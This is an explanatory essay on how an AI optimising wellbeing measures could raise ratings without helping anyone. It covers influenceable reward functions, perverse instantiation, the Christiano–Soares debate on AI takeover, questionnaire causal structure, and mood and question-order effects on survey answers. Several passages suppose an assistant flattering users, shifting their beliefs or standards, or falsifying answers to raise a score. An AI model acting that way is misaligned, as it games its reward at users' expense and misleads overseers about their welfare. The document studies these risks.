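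A majority preference does not prove that reality is good for people, just as the popularity of wealth does not prove that everyone should value it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the argument as stronger as an inference to the best explanation. On this version, people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable in itself. This version fails if something else explains their answers better.

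The philosopher Felipe De Brigard proposed that people simply prefer the life they already have. He reversed the case by asking American students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. When life outside would be much worse, only 3 of 24 chose to leave for reality. In another version, life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced so far, and 59 per cent preferred to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard restates this explanation and adds that some users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there.

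These results show that few people would choose reality however miserable it was, but people may still give reality some weight. Someone could value it a good deal and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a miserable life. Basil Smith also objected that De Brigard's samples were small and that participants would lose all their existing relationships by leaving the machine. Smith's own experiments suggested that this loss may have made the preference for the status quo look significantly stronger than it was. Weijers accepts the criticism but thinks that a non-negligible bias remains.

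Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. In an early run, 75 of 124 students thought Boris should connect permanently, compared with 45 of 93 when the scenario did not balance his past in this way. Weijers concludes that the balanced scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. Even in that scenario, about two-fifths of the students still preferred reality for Boris.

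Many participants also fail to imagine the case as Nozick described it. In Weijers's test, about a third of those who refused the machine rejected one of the case's conditions, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence against the claim that expertise protects philosophers from such biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality showed some failure of imagination, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it.

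These experiments don't refute the hedonist column of the table or the desire column. On a desire theory, entering the machine harms someone who wants to live in reality and may benefit someone who doesn't. An assistant could therefore ask its users whether they want comforting illusions before it provides any, but their answers would be a reliable guide only if their desires were also reliable.

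### Adaptive preferences

Some people want little because they have learned that they cannot get more. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour, the political theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person's awareness or choice, and Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

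The economist Amartya Sen argued that lasting deprivation has this effect on a large scale. People who live in poverty or under another person's control may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they cannot hope to get. Their reported happiness then makes them seem better off than they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, without a reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as wrong.

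Sen and Nussbaum concluded that neither pleasure nor satisfied desire is an adequate measure of wellbeing. They proposed looking at what people are actually able to do and be, which is close to the objective-list view. A programme like the one in Andhra Pradesh could lower the women's life-satisfaction ratings at first, so an AI that maximised those ratings would have a reason to discourage it.

But people also adapt in ways that seem good for them. Someone who loses their hearing may give up music, take up painting and come to love it. A therapist may help a perfectionist accept ordinary work. A theory that dismissed every preference shaped by limited options would dismiss most human preferences.

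One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the person would endorse the change if they understood how it came about. Another is to ask whether anyone could have removed the obstacle instead. The deaf musician's adaptation makes sense because nobody can restore their hearing. An assistant that could have helped its user mend a friendship cannot excuse lowering the user's standards on the same grounds. The endorsement test is less reliable when the agent making the change is skilled at persuasion, because that agent could also produce the endorsement.

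### Changing the person who judges

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns this weakness into a mathematical problem. Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, in which the AI observes a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward set by one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. In the table above, better circumstances are changes to the state, while rosy beliefs, lower standards and a better mood are changes to θ.

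Their main example concerns Bob, who does not want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. If it stops, he returns to his original views. Bob's evaluation of each action depends on which views he holds when it occurs:

| Bob's views | The AI does nothing | The AI shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
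| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each action by the views Bob holds at that moment. Doing nothing earns 10 a day. Showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first day, when he objects, and 100 on each later day, when he approves. Doing nothing therefore earns more over two days (20 versus 0), but showing conspiracy theories earns more over three days (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). If Bob kept his original views throughout, he would score three days of conspiracy theories at −300.

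Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one. If the long-run average reward after influence exceeds the best average available without it, a real-time maximiser will influence the person, provided it counts rewards far enough ahead. The AI therefore gains by making people easier to satisfy whenever it can do so and has time to recover the initial loss.

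Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the user's later loss of trust. A longer horizon would include that loss.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when people's evaluations change:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
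|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI may lock in early views, or satisfy them at the person's later expense |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI has no reason to help people develop beyond that point, and unwanted influence remains possible |
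| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Inaction is often the only permitted policy |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Clickbait can win, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone must choose the version, and pursuing its goals can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Inaction is often the only permitted policy |

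Under initial reward, the AI cannot change the standard it works to by changing Bob's mind, but this does not make initial reward safe. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he values, the AI will keep him one. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will hate it once he starts.

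Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chat assistants to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The training therefore rewards anything that improves the rater's opinion of the answer, including flattery and withholding information.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, permits a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no active AI. Among those policies, it selects one that no alternative improves on for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, which seems right. But the same rewards and transitions also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise, but once it has, she is full of energy and glad it did. ParetoUD forbids this nudge too. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana,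 and no rule that considers only the rewards and transitions can do both.

A defender of real-time reward could answer that, if the numbers are correct, converting Bob is best for him because he gains far more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes both that wellbeing adds up over time and that a point for the original Bob equals a point for the converted one. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting the original Bob increase his objection in proportion to the horizon would not help, because the converted Bob could increase his approval to match.

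The examples are deliberately simple and use invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function in advance. A real system would have to estimate these functions from behaviour and ratings, and would still have to choose between them.

### A capable system with a small concern for welfare

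Bob's AI can only choose what to show him, but a far more capable system might be able to alter faces, bodies and brains. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed in 2001 that designers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then use what those machines learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiling faces. Hibbard answered that any competent recogniser could tell a picture from a person.

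The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The system meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The paralysed smile is gaming on all four theories of wellbeing, but a hedonist would have to count the pleasure from the electrodes as a benefit.

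Perverse instantiation might seem to require a system that cares only about smiles or happiness. A system with many other aims and only a small concern for welfare could act in the same way, by the following reasoning:

1. The system gives a small weight to some variable connected with human welfare.
2. It spends resources on that variable until they would do more for its other aims.
3. For whatever it spends, it chooses the actions that raise the variable most per unit of resources.
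4. If altering minds or reports raises the variable more cheaply than improving lives, the system will alter minds or reports.

The fourth step depends on which variable has the weight. If it is a smile or a rating, the method that uses the fewest resources may bypass wellbeing altogether, whereas any method of raising wellbeing itself has to produce wellbeing. The small weight limits how much the system uses, but that limit may still be generous, since a trillionth of the Sun's output is about twenty times as much energy as humanity now uses. A system with such resources might be able to improve everyone's life easily, but it would still choose a method that achieves the same score with fewer resources and use the rest elsewhere.

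Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training on human preferences, discussed weak concern of this kind in 2023 with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Christiano argued that an AI which took over might well care a little about the weaker beings around it, as humans do. He estimated that humans would collectively give more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. He also argued that training puts hardly any pressure on an AI to eliminate such a small concern and may encourage it, because developers train AI systems to imitate people and to be kind to them. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

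Soares replied that an AI could "care about people's preferences" in many ways, most of which would go badly. It might grant wishes, which only the most careful people would use without ruining themselves. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in the relevant sense. He expected that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship instead of giving them what they wanted.

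Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes trying something else when the creatures being helped dislike the help. He argued that respect for people's autonomy and present wishes would be enough to avoid outcomes they consider as bad as death, and that a helper who was unsure could leave them alone. Soares worried that, because people's preferences are not very consistent, they might endorse every step of a process that leads somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He conceded at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with arbitrary drives would keep existing humans alive and warp them to suit its own preferences instead of killing them.

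Yudkowsky and Soares were still pessimistic in 2025. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training would leave a superintelligence with strange preferences that its developers neither chose nor could predict, and that happy, free human beings would almost certainly not be the best way to satisfy them. On this view, even a system that gained something from delighted users might find a better source of it than people.

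An obvious objection is that such a system would understand that people do not mean paralysed smiles when they say "happy". Yudkowsky's side has long answered that a system can understand this without caring. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts this but argues that early understanding makes the right motives more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness but produced humans who care about other things. The essay points out that humans could not have evolved to value genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it until recently. AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty much earlier in their development.

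This reply succeeds only if training attaches the system's motives to the right concept and the attachment lasts as the system becomes more capable. A system that understands people well will have one concept of what is good for a user and another of what the user will rate highly. The same answer usually fits both concepts, and training on those cases cannot determine which one the system's motives attach to. When the two differ, a developer who rewards high ratings strengthens the motive to get them. The reply is therefore more plausible for systems whose developers use some other evidence about what helps people.

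The other reply is that the system might care about people's own wishes, as Christiano suggested. A false belief that one has a friend would then not satisfy the wish for a real one. The system would have to give weight to the wishes people have before it influences them, since otherwise it could replace those wishes with ones that are easier to grant, as Bob's AI does. It would also have to care about the people who already exist, because a system that cared about satisfied wishes in general could create new beings who wanted very little. Finally, it would have to care enough, compared with its other aims, not to pursue those aims in ways that people would hate.

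## Studies of which questionnaire items are causes and which are effects

A developer who wants better evidence than a thumbs-up about what helps people may turn to a questionnaire. Most questionnaires devised by psychologists and doctors combine several answers into one score, which can mix causes and effects. For example, "I feel hopeless" usually reports an effect of depression, whereas "I have lost my job" reports a possible cause. If an AI changes one item directly, what happens to the person depends on whether that item is a cause or an effect.

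### Effect items and cause items

The answer to an effect item results from the state that the questionnaire is meant to measure. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, gives life satisfaction as an example: people who are satisfied with their lives tend to agree that "The conditions of my life are excellent". A cause item asks about something that produces or makes up the state. For example, some researchers measure life stress by counting divorces, bereavements, job losses and house moves, which are events that cause stress.

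Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, write the two models as follows:

Effect items: *x*ᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Cause items: η = γ₁*x*₁ + γ₂*x*₂ + … + γₙ*x*ₙ + ζ

Here η is the state, *x*ᵢ is the answer to item *i*, and ε and ζ are errors. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the answer to item *i* responds to the state, and the weight γᵢ measures how much the item contributes to the state.

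In a strict formative model, ζ is zero and the items make up the state by definition. For example, a researcher may define socioeconomic status as a weighted sum of income and education. Status then consists only of those two items, so removing education would change what is measured. By contrast, removing one of several effect items only makes the measurement less accurate.

Items that cause the same state can also relate quite differently to other variables. Antonoplis cites surveys in which Americans with higher incomes reported less stress, while those with more education reported more. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about status and stress depending on whether they measured status by income or by education.

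### The PHQ-9 and the EQ-5D

Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, draw causal graphs for two widely used health questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, patients rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Its usual graph runs from the state to the items:

depression → loss of interest, low mood, tiredness, poor concentration, changed appetite and four other symptoms

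On the EQ-5D, patients report problems in five areas of health. Analysts convert the answers into a single value for health-related quality of life, often with weights based on the public's preferences between health states. Franklin and colleagues think that this graph should run from the items to the state:

mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, anxiety or depression → health-related quality of life

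They also draw each graph with the arrows reversed and describe the two versions as competing hypotheses. Depression might be only a convenient name for a pattern of symptoms that arise separately, such as tiredness from ageing. The reversed EQ-5D graph is harder to believe, because it implies that a better quality of life improves a person's ability to walk.

Directly changing one item has different consequences in the two usual graphs. Franklin and colleagues imagine that cognitive behavioural therapy reduces a patient's overeating but not their depression. If the appetite item falls from 3 to 0, the PHQ-9 total falls by 3 points, but the patient is as depressed as before. To use the total to measure the therapy's effect on depression, researchers must assume that the therapy affects the items only through depression.

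Franklin and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how some items, such as hopelessness or thoughts of self-harm, could change while depression stayed the same. That is reasonable for a therapy not designed around the questionnaire, but less reassuring for an AI assistant whose reward depends on the total score, which might talk a patient into giving a lower answer about hopelessness.

On the EQ-5D, a drug that relieves a patient's pain improves their health-related quality of life by definition, even if nothing else changes. But changing the recorded answer from "severe pain" to "no pain" raises the calculated value by the same amount, even though the patient is still in pain. Under a formative model that defines quality of life from the recorded answers, treatment and falsification therefore produce the same improvement.

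A single total can also rise while one of its parts gets worse. An AI that maximised the EQ-5D value could relieve pain with a drug that left the patient unsteady on their feet, if the pain relief raised the value more than the loss of mobility lowered it.

### Tetrad tests

Some researchers have tried to work out the direction of the arrows from the answers themselves. One method, confirmatory tetrad analysis, uses covariances, which measure how far two answers rise and fall together. Suppose that one state causes the answers to four items and that the items' errors are independent. The covariance between items *i* and *j* is then λᵢλⱼφ, where φ is the variance of the state. It follows that

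σ₁₂σ₃₄ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄φ² = σ₁₃σ₂₄

The difference between the two products is called a tetrad, and under this model it is zero. For example, if the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and φ is 1, both products equal 0.3024. If the items are causes, the model does not restrict their covariances in this way, so the tetrads need not be zero.

*Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions* (Gamst-Klaussen, Gudex and Olsen, 2018) applied the test to online survey answers from 7,933 people in six countries, of whom 6,173 had a chronic disease and the rest counted as healthy. The published rank correlations roughly show why a single common cause fits badly. If four items share one cause, then splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations should give about the same product however the items are paired. The correlation between mobility and self-care (0.57) times the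 one between pain and anxiety or depression (0.35) is 0.20, but the correlation between mobility and anxiety or depression (0.26) times the one between self-care and pain (0.42) is 0.11.

Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues compared three models of the five items. If all five are effects, 15 tetrads must vanish. If pain and anxiety/depression are causes, nine must vanish, and if mobility is also a cause, only three must. The third model, in which self-care and usual activities are the only effects, fitted best, but it also had the fewest restrictions to violate. The tetrad test rejected all three models. Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues point out that such rejections are usual in large samples, and the third model had a satisfactory fit in a confirmatory factor analysis.

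Among the 6,403 survey respondents who reported any problem, 47 per cent had pain or anxiety or depression without any difficulty in moving, washing, dressing or carrying out their usual activities. Only 1.5 per cent had such difficulties without pain, anxiety or depression. This suggests that symptoms come first, but respondents answered the survey only once. The same pattern would appear if one underlying illness caused slight pain early on and trouble with dressing only when it became severe.

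The result partly conflicts with the graph that Franklin and colleagues prefer, in which all five items are causes. They complain that the debate over the EQ-5D has often relied on data where theory or a thought experiment would be a better guide. The self-care item gives their complaint some support. If a therapist teaches a stroke patient to dress without help, most people would say that the patient's quality of life has improved. Self-care is then a cause in this case, even if its survey correlations resemble those of an effect.

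Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues describe a tetrad test that Bollen and colleagues ran on the QLQ-C30, a 30-item questionnaire for people with cancer. Bollen and colleagues concluded that shortness of breath, sleep problems and loss of appetite were causes, while overall health and overall quality of life were effects. Loss of appetite is an effect on the PHQ-9, but the two classifications can both be right, since loss of appetite from chemotherapy can lower a patient's quality of life, and depression can cause loss of appetite. Whether an item is a cause or an effect depends on the state that researchers want to measure and on the people who answer.

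### Response shift

Serious illness can also cause a response shift, in which a person's answer changes while the state asked about stays the same. Response shift has three forms:

- Recalibration is a change in standards. After months of chemotherapy, a patient may call a pain "mild" that they would once have called "severe".
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life counts. Pain may come to matter less to a patient's view of their quality of life, and family more.
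- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the question means to the person. A patient may start to include religious faith in "quality of life", having never considered it before.

Researchers often detect response shift with a procedure that Frans Oort published in 2005. Patients answer the same questionnaire twice, and the researcher fits the effect-item model to both sets of answers, adding an intercept for each item, τᵢ, which is the answer expected when the state is at zero. A change in an intercept or in the size of the errors indicates recalibration. A change in a loading indicates reprioritisation, and a loading that is zero on only one occasion indicates reconceptualisation. After allowing for these changes, the researcher treats the remaining difference in η as true change.

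Oort's procedure can miss a response shift that affects every item in proportion to its loading λᵢ. Suppose an assistant persuades a patient to expect less from life, and every intercept rises by λᵢ*c*. The expected answers are then λᵢη + τᵢ + λᵢ*c*, which equals λᵢ(η + *c*) + τᵢ. They would be the same if the patient's state had really improved by *c*. So the procedure is better at detecting a change in the answers about pain alone than a general lowering of standards.

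Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, showed that the result can also depend on whether the model treats items as causes or effects. They gave the QLQ-C30 to 258 patients at a hospital in Turin just after they were diagnosed with colorectal cancer, and again six months later. They then analysed the same answers twice, once with pain and fatigue as effects of quality of life and once with them as causes. They treated overall health, overall quality of life and daily functioning as effects in both analyses.

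When Testa and colleagues modelled pain as an effect, its loading changed from −1.25 to −0.97. They interpreted this response shift as reprioritisation, meaning that pain had become less important to the patients' quality of life. They found no response shift when they modelled pain and fatigue as causes. The estimated improvement was similar in both analyses, at 3.87 points out of 100 with effect items and 3.53 with cause items. The two starting models also fitted about equally well, so the data could not show which conclusion about response shift was right.

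The cause-item analysis has no parameter that would reveal recalibration of pain or fatigue, so Testa and colleagues had to check separately that the questions within each of those scales worked the same way on both occasions. If patients had lowered their standards for all the pain questions together, that check could have missed the change.

### Good fit without an intervention

These methods all use answers that nobody was trying to influence. A model can fit such answers well and still wrongly predict what will happen when someone changes an item. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* reports that a common-factor model had an excellent fit even to responses to meaningless items, although comparison with another model gave reason to discard the common-factor model.

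Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove that radically different causal accounts can imply identical data. They consider items with two possible answers, such as whether or not a person has a symptom, and three explanations of why the answers are associated:

- A hidden state causes all of them, as on the PHQ-9.
- The symptoms affect one another. For example, poor sleep causes tiredness, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate.
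- The symptoms are independent causes of some effect, and the researcher has studied only cases where that effect occurred. This selection creates associations that the wider population doesn't have.

Some models in which a hidden depression causes every symptom predict the same distribution of answers as models in which the symptoms affect one another, so no amount of survey data can distinguish them. Their predictions about treatment still differ. If a hidden depression causes every symptom, a sleeping pill that acts only on sleep will not change the other symptoms. If the symptoms affect one another, better sleep may reduce tiredness and improve concentration.

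The same problem arises in a randomised trial if researchers look only at the total score. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022) point out in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* that a treatment may raise the score by improving the underlying state or by acting on the items directly, and that a factor model can fit well in either case. But if the treatment acts only through one underlying state, its effect on each item must be proportional to that item's loading, which researchers can test. A similar rule applies to the items' associations with later outcomes.

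VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, whose five items people rate from 1 to 7. Earlier research on older Americans had found that higher ratings on four of the items went with a 15 to 28 per cent lower risk of dying within four years. For "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was 2 per cent and could easily have been chance. Using data on 12,135 people, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt rejected the hypothesis that the scale measures a single state responsible for all its associations with mortality. They still consider the scale useful. The finding could mean either that several states influence the answers or that the things the items describe have effects of their own.

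The proportionality rule could expose some kinds of gaming. Suppose two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. Help that raises life satisfaction by 0.5 should then raise the answers by 0.4 and 0.3. If an assistant praises its user's achievements and only the answer about achievement goes up, the change breaks the rule. But real help with one part of the user's life could break it in the same way, and praise that lifted the user's mood and raised the answers by 0.4 and 0.3 would satisfy it. The test can show that a change did not work through a single common state, but passing it does not show that the change did the user any good.

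### Where common indicators stand

Income and social contact are plausible causes of wellbeing, but item studies are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. Antonoplis treats income as a cause item of socioeconomic status because having more money is part of having more resources. This classification follows from the definition of status, so it does not show that money improves anyone's life.

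Social contact covers several different things. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) discusses a study of 76,362 nurses that used an index of religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marital status. The quarter of nurses with the highest scores had a 21 per cent lower rate of coronary heart disease than the quarter with the lowest. When the researchers looked at each item separately, only attending religious services more than once a week had a clear association with the disease, and even that may reflect other differences between the nurses. An AI that raised people's scores by finding them more groups to join might therefore not reduce their risk of heart disease. A 2026 review, *Social connection and cognitive health*, adds that such indices usually give every item equal weight and assume no measurement error, and that these assumptions are often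 wrong.

Ratings of a service can mix causes and effects too. Jensen, Gerritsen and colleagues (2017), in *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families*, surveyed 1,077 relatives of intensive-care patients in Denmark and the Netherlands. They could not find a model of several kinds of satisfaction that worked equally well in both countries. They suspected that they had treated causes of satisfaction as its effects. Honest information, for example, can make relatives satisfied. A further analysis of satisfaction with communication supported their suspicion. A thumbs-up is simpler because it records one overall opinion, but it doesn't record what produced that opinion.

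The table places eight indicators relative to wellbeing. Some of these positions depend on the theory of wellbeing, most obviously mood, which a hedonist counts as part of wellbeing. The entries for facial expression, thumbs-up and time spent are based on reasoning about how each signal arises, which is weaker support than an experiment.

| Indicator | Position in the graph | What else moves it | How firm the classification is |
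|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Downstream | Mood, standards, the order of the questions, a wish to please | Fairly firm that the answer is an effect; doubtful that it is an effect of one single state |
| Momentary mood | Between wellbeing and the report | Praise, drugs, pain, temperament | Uncertain; Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues suggest that severe anxiety or depression acts as a cause and mild forms more as an effect |
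| Facial expression | Downstream of mood | Company, politeness, acting, control of the facial muscles | Firm that a smile is an effect; weaker that it reflects wellbeing |
| Thumbs-up | Downstream of the user's opinion of one answer | Flattery, agreement, style, who bothers to rate | Firm as an effect of opinion; weak as an effect of wellbeing |
| Time spent with a product | No fixed position; it may reflect usefulness or loneliness, and may displace sleep or friends | Notifications, habit, boredom, slow answers | Weak |
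| Sleep | Mainly upstream, but depression also disturbs it | Sedatives, shift work, errors in a tracker | Moderate; a tetrad test on the QLQ-C30 favoured sleep problems as a cause, but the PHQ-9 treats them as an effect |
| Income | Upstream | Overtime, inheritance, false returns | Firm as part of socioeconomic status; its effect on wellbeing needs separate evidence |
| Social contact | Upstream, but people who feel well may also seek more company | Illness, duty, living arrangements, which contacts count | Weak for a combined index, because its items can have different effects |

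## Experiments that change the indicator and leave circumstances alone

Causal graphs don't show how far an AI could move each indicator without improving anyone's life, or how much effort that would take. Experiments can help measure both. A researcher changes the questionnaire or the respondent's mood or beliefs, leaves circumstances alone, and compares the answers with a control group's. Some experiments affect the report, at the end of the causal chain, and others affect judgement or mood, which come earlier.

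### The order of the questions

In January 2008 Gallup, the company behind the World Poll, began interviewing 1,000 Americans every night about their health and wellbeing. Early in each interview, people rated their lives from 0 to 10 on the Cantril ladder. It was an election year, so Gallup opened with political questions, such as which party people identified with and whom they would vote for.

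From 6 January 2009, Gallup asked political questions of only a random half of each night's sample and began the other interviews with the ladder question. It did this for three months at 1,000 interviews a night, reaching about 90,000 people. People asked the political questions first placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than the rest.

That is a very large effect for a few harmless questions. In the same survey, unemployed people placed themselves about 0.8 of a rung below full-time workers. For unemployment to lower the national average by 0.6, about three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs. A severe recession that cut incomes by 5 per cent and raised unemployment by five percentage points would lower the average by only about 0.06.

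The political questions also changed how people described the previous day, which was already over when they were interviewed. People who had answered them were 1.7 percentage points more likely to report a lot of stress that day. They were also 3.6 points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, although about 16 other questions came between the ladder and that question.

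In April 2009 Gallup added a question after the political ones, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap between the two halves of the sample fell to less than 0.1 of a rung, and the national average rose abruptly. The economy would have had to more than double in size to produce the same rise through income.

Gallup later worked with the Princeton economist Angus Deaton to estimate what people would have answered in 2008 without the political questions. The correction raised the average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans whom Gallup classed as "thriving" from 45.1 to 48.9 per cent. It is about half the gap found in the experiment, so the size of the effect in 2008 remains uncertain.

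The effect also depends on who is answering. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that a question about the direction of the country lowered life evaluations only among people who disapproved of that direction. African Americans rated their lives higher after interviewers asked them about President Obama's performance. Deaton and Stone conclude that such effects are hard to remove and can change which groups appear to be better off. An assistant that knew its user's opinions could therefore use almost no resources to raise the next answer through its choice of opening question.

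Changing the questions can raise people's ratings without making the measurement worse. In *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, an experiment with university students, those who first rated separate parts of their lives gave overall ratings that were higher, less varied, more reliable and more valid. The opening questions may have reminded them of good things they would otherwise have left out. If so, their ratings could be more accurate than ratings given without those questions, but a developer who compared the two would see an improvement in students' lives that had not happened.

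### Mood at the time of answering

An intervention on mood acts one step earlier in the chain. In the best-known experiment on this step, published in 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned fewer than a hundred students on sunny and rainy days. The students reported being happier and more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather.

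Schwarz and Clore's explanation was that people use their present mood to judge their lives, but stop relying on it once they notice that it has another source. Later experiments seemed to support this. People gave higher ratings after finding a dime on a photocopier or receiving a bar of chocolate, though neither was worth enough to make them noticeably richer.

If this is right, the assistant's well-timed compliments would work. But a better mood doesn't raise every rating. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how feelings affect judgements, describes an experiment in which people spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The pleasant room raised ratings of general wellbeing but lowered satisfaction with housing, presumably because people's own rooms compared badly with it.

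Much larger studies have since cast doubt on the weather effect. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) compared the life-satisfaction ratings of over a million Americans, interviewed across all 50 states over five years, with the weather on the day they answered. Most weather conditions had no association with the ratings, and the few associations that appeared were small. Yap and colleagues (2017) reported nine further tests of whether mood affects judgements of wellbeing, including attempts to repeat the classic experiments with more participants, and found mostly small and inconsistent effects.

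Studies still disagree about whether weather affects reported life satisfaction. Lucas and Lawless compared different people, whose ratings differ for many lasting reasons, and used the whole day's weather instead of the weather at the hour of the interview. Both choices make a small effect harder to find. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, used two large Canadian health surveys and found a statistically significant effect, stronger among women and people in poor health. *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a 2025 review, cites German research in which people reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days, though it also cites Schwarz and Clore's original experiment as support.

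Even a reliable weather effect would not prove that mood distorts the answers. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on a large study in which sunshine on the day of the interview affected life satisfaction more among people who worked outdoors. A farmer has a better day working in the sun than in the rain, so the weather is partly a change in the farmer's circumstances.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher can change mood without changing the rest of the day. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that put most participants into a good or bad mood and then asked about their work, health and personality. Mood had little or no effect on the answers. A few items, including job satisfaction and support from colleagues, showed hints of an effect, but the researchers ran so many tests that some of these could easily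 be due to chance.

People also give somewhat different answers when an interviewer asks them twice to rate their lives, and critics have taken this as evidence that people invent their ratings on the spot. According to Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, the two answers correlate at no more than about 0.6 even within a one-hour interview, but that is normal for any single question. Mood is unlikely to change much within an hour, so most of the difference between the answers probably has another cause, such as hesitation between a 6 and a 7.

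*What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* suggests that people draw both on stable knowledge of their lives and on whatever comes to mind. This fits the evidence better than the view that an answer reflects only present mood. A person asked about life as a whole can recall a marriage, a job and an illness, which will not have changed since yesterday.

When an assistant asks its user every evening to rate the day's happiness, the user has much less stable knowledge to draw on than someone judging their life as a whole in a survey. Flattery may therefore affect the daily rating more than sunshine affects life-satisfaction ratings. The assistant can also try many kinds of message and keep the ones that raise the rating, whereas nobody chose the weather for its effect on ratings. So the large weather studies are reassuring about national life-satisfaction surveys, but only weakly reassuring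 about an AI that tries to raise a daily score.

### Beliefs about one's own feelings

Experimenters can also change what people think they feel. Victoria Hollis and colleagues tested this with skin sensors in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018). Skin conducts electricity slightly better when a person sweats, which happens during many kinds of excitement, so the sensors can detect arousal but not whether it is pleasant.

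The researchers gave 64 participants feedback from such a sensor. The system described a strong signal as "alert and engaged" to some participants and as "stressed" to others, while a control group received no description. The labels significantly changed how participants judged their own emotions. Many participants had ways of testing the system against their own experience, but they still deferred to it. Some overruled their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings.

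A separate survey of 188 people suggests why. Many expected automatic emotion trackers to measure their emotional experience objectively. An assistant connected to a user's watch could exploit that trust by telling the user they had been energetic and engaged all day, then asking for a rating. It would not have to lie, because the same signal is consistent with either description.

These results leave open whether the labels changed people's feelings or only their beliefs about their feelings. A person who is told they are stressed may become stressed or may only come to believe it, and their answers would look the same in both cases.

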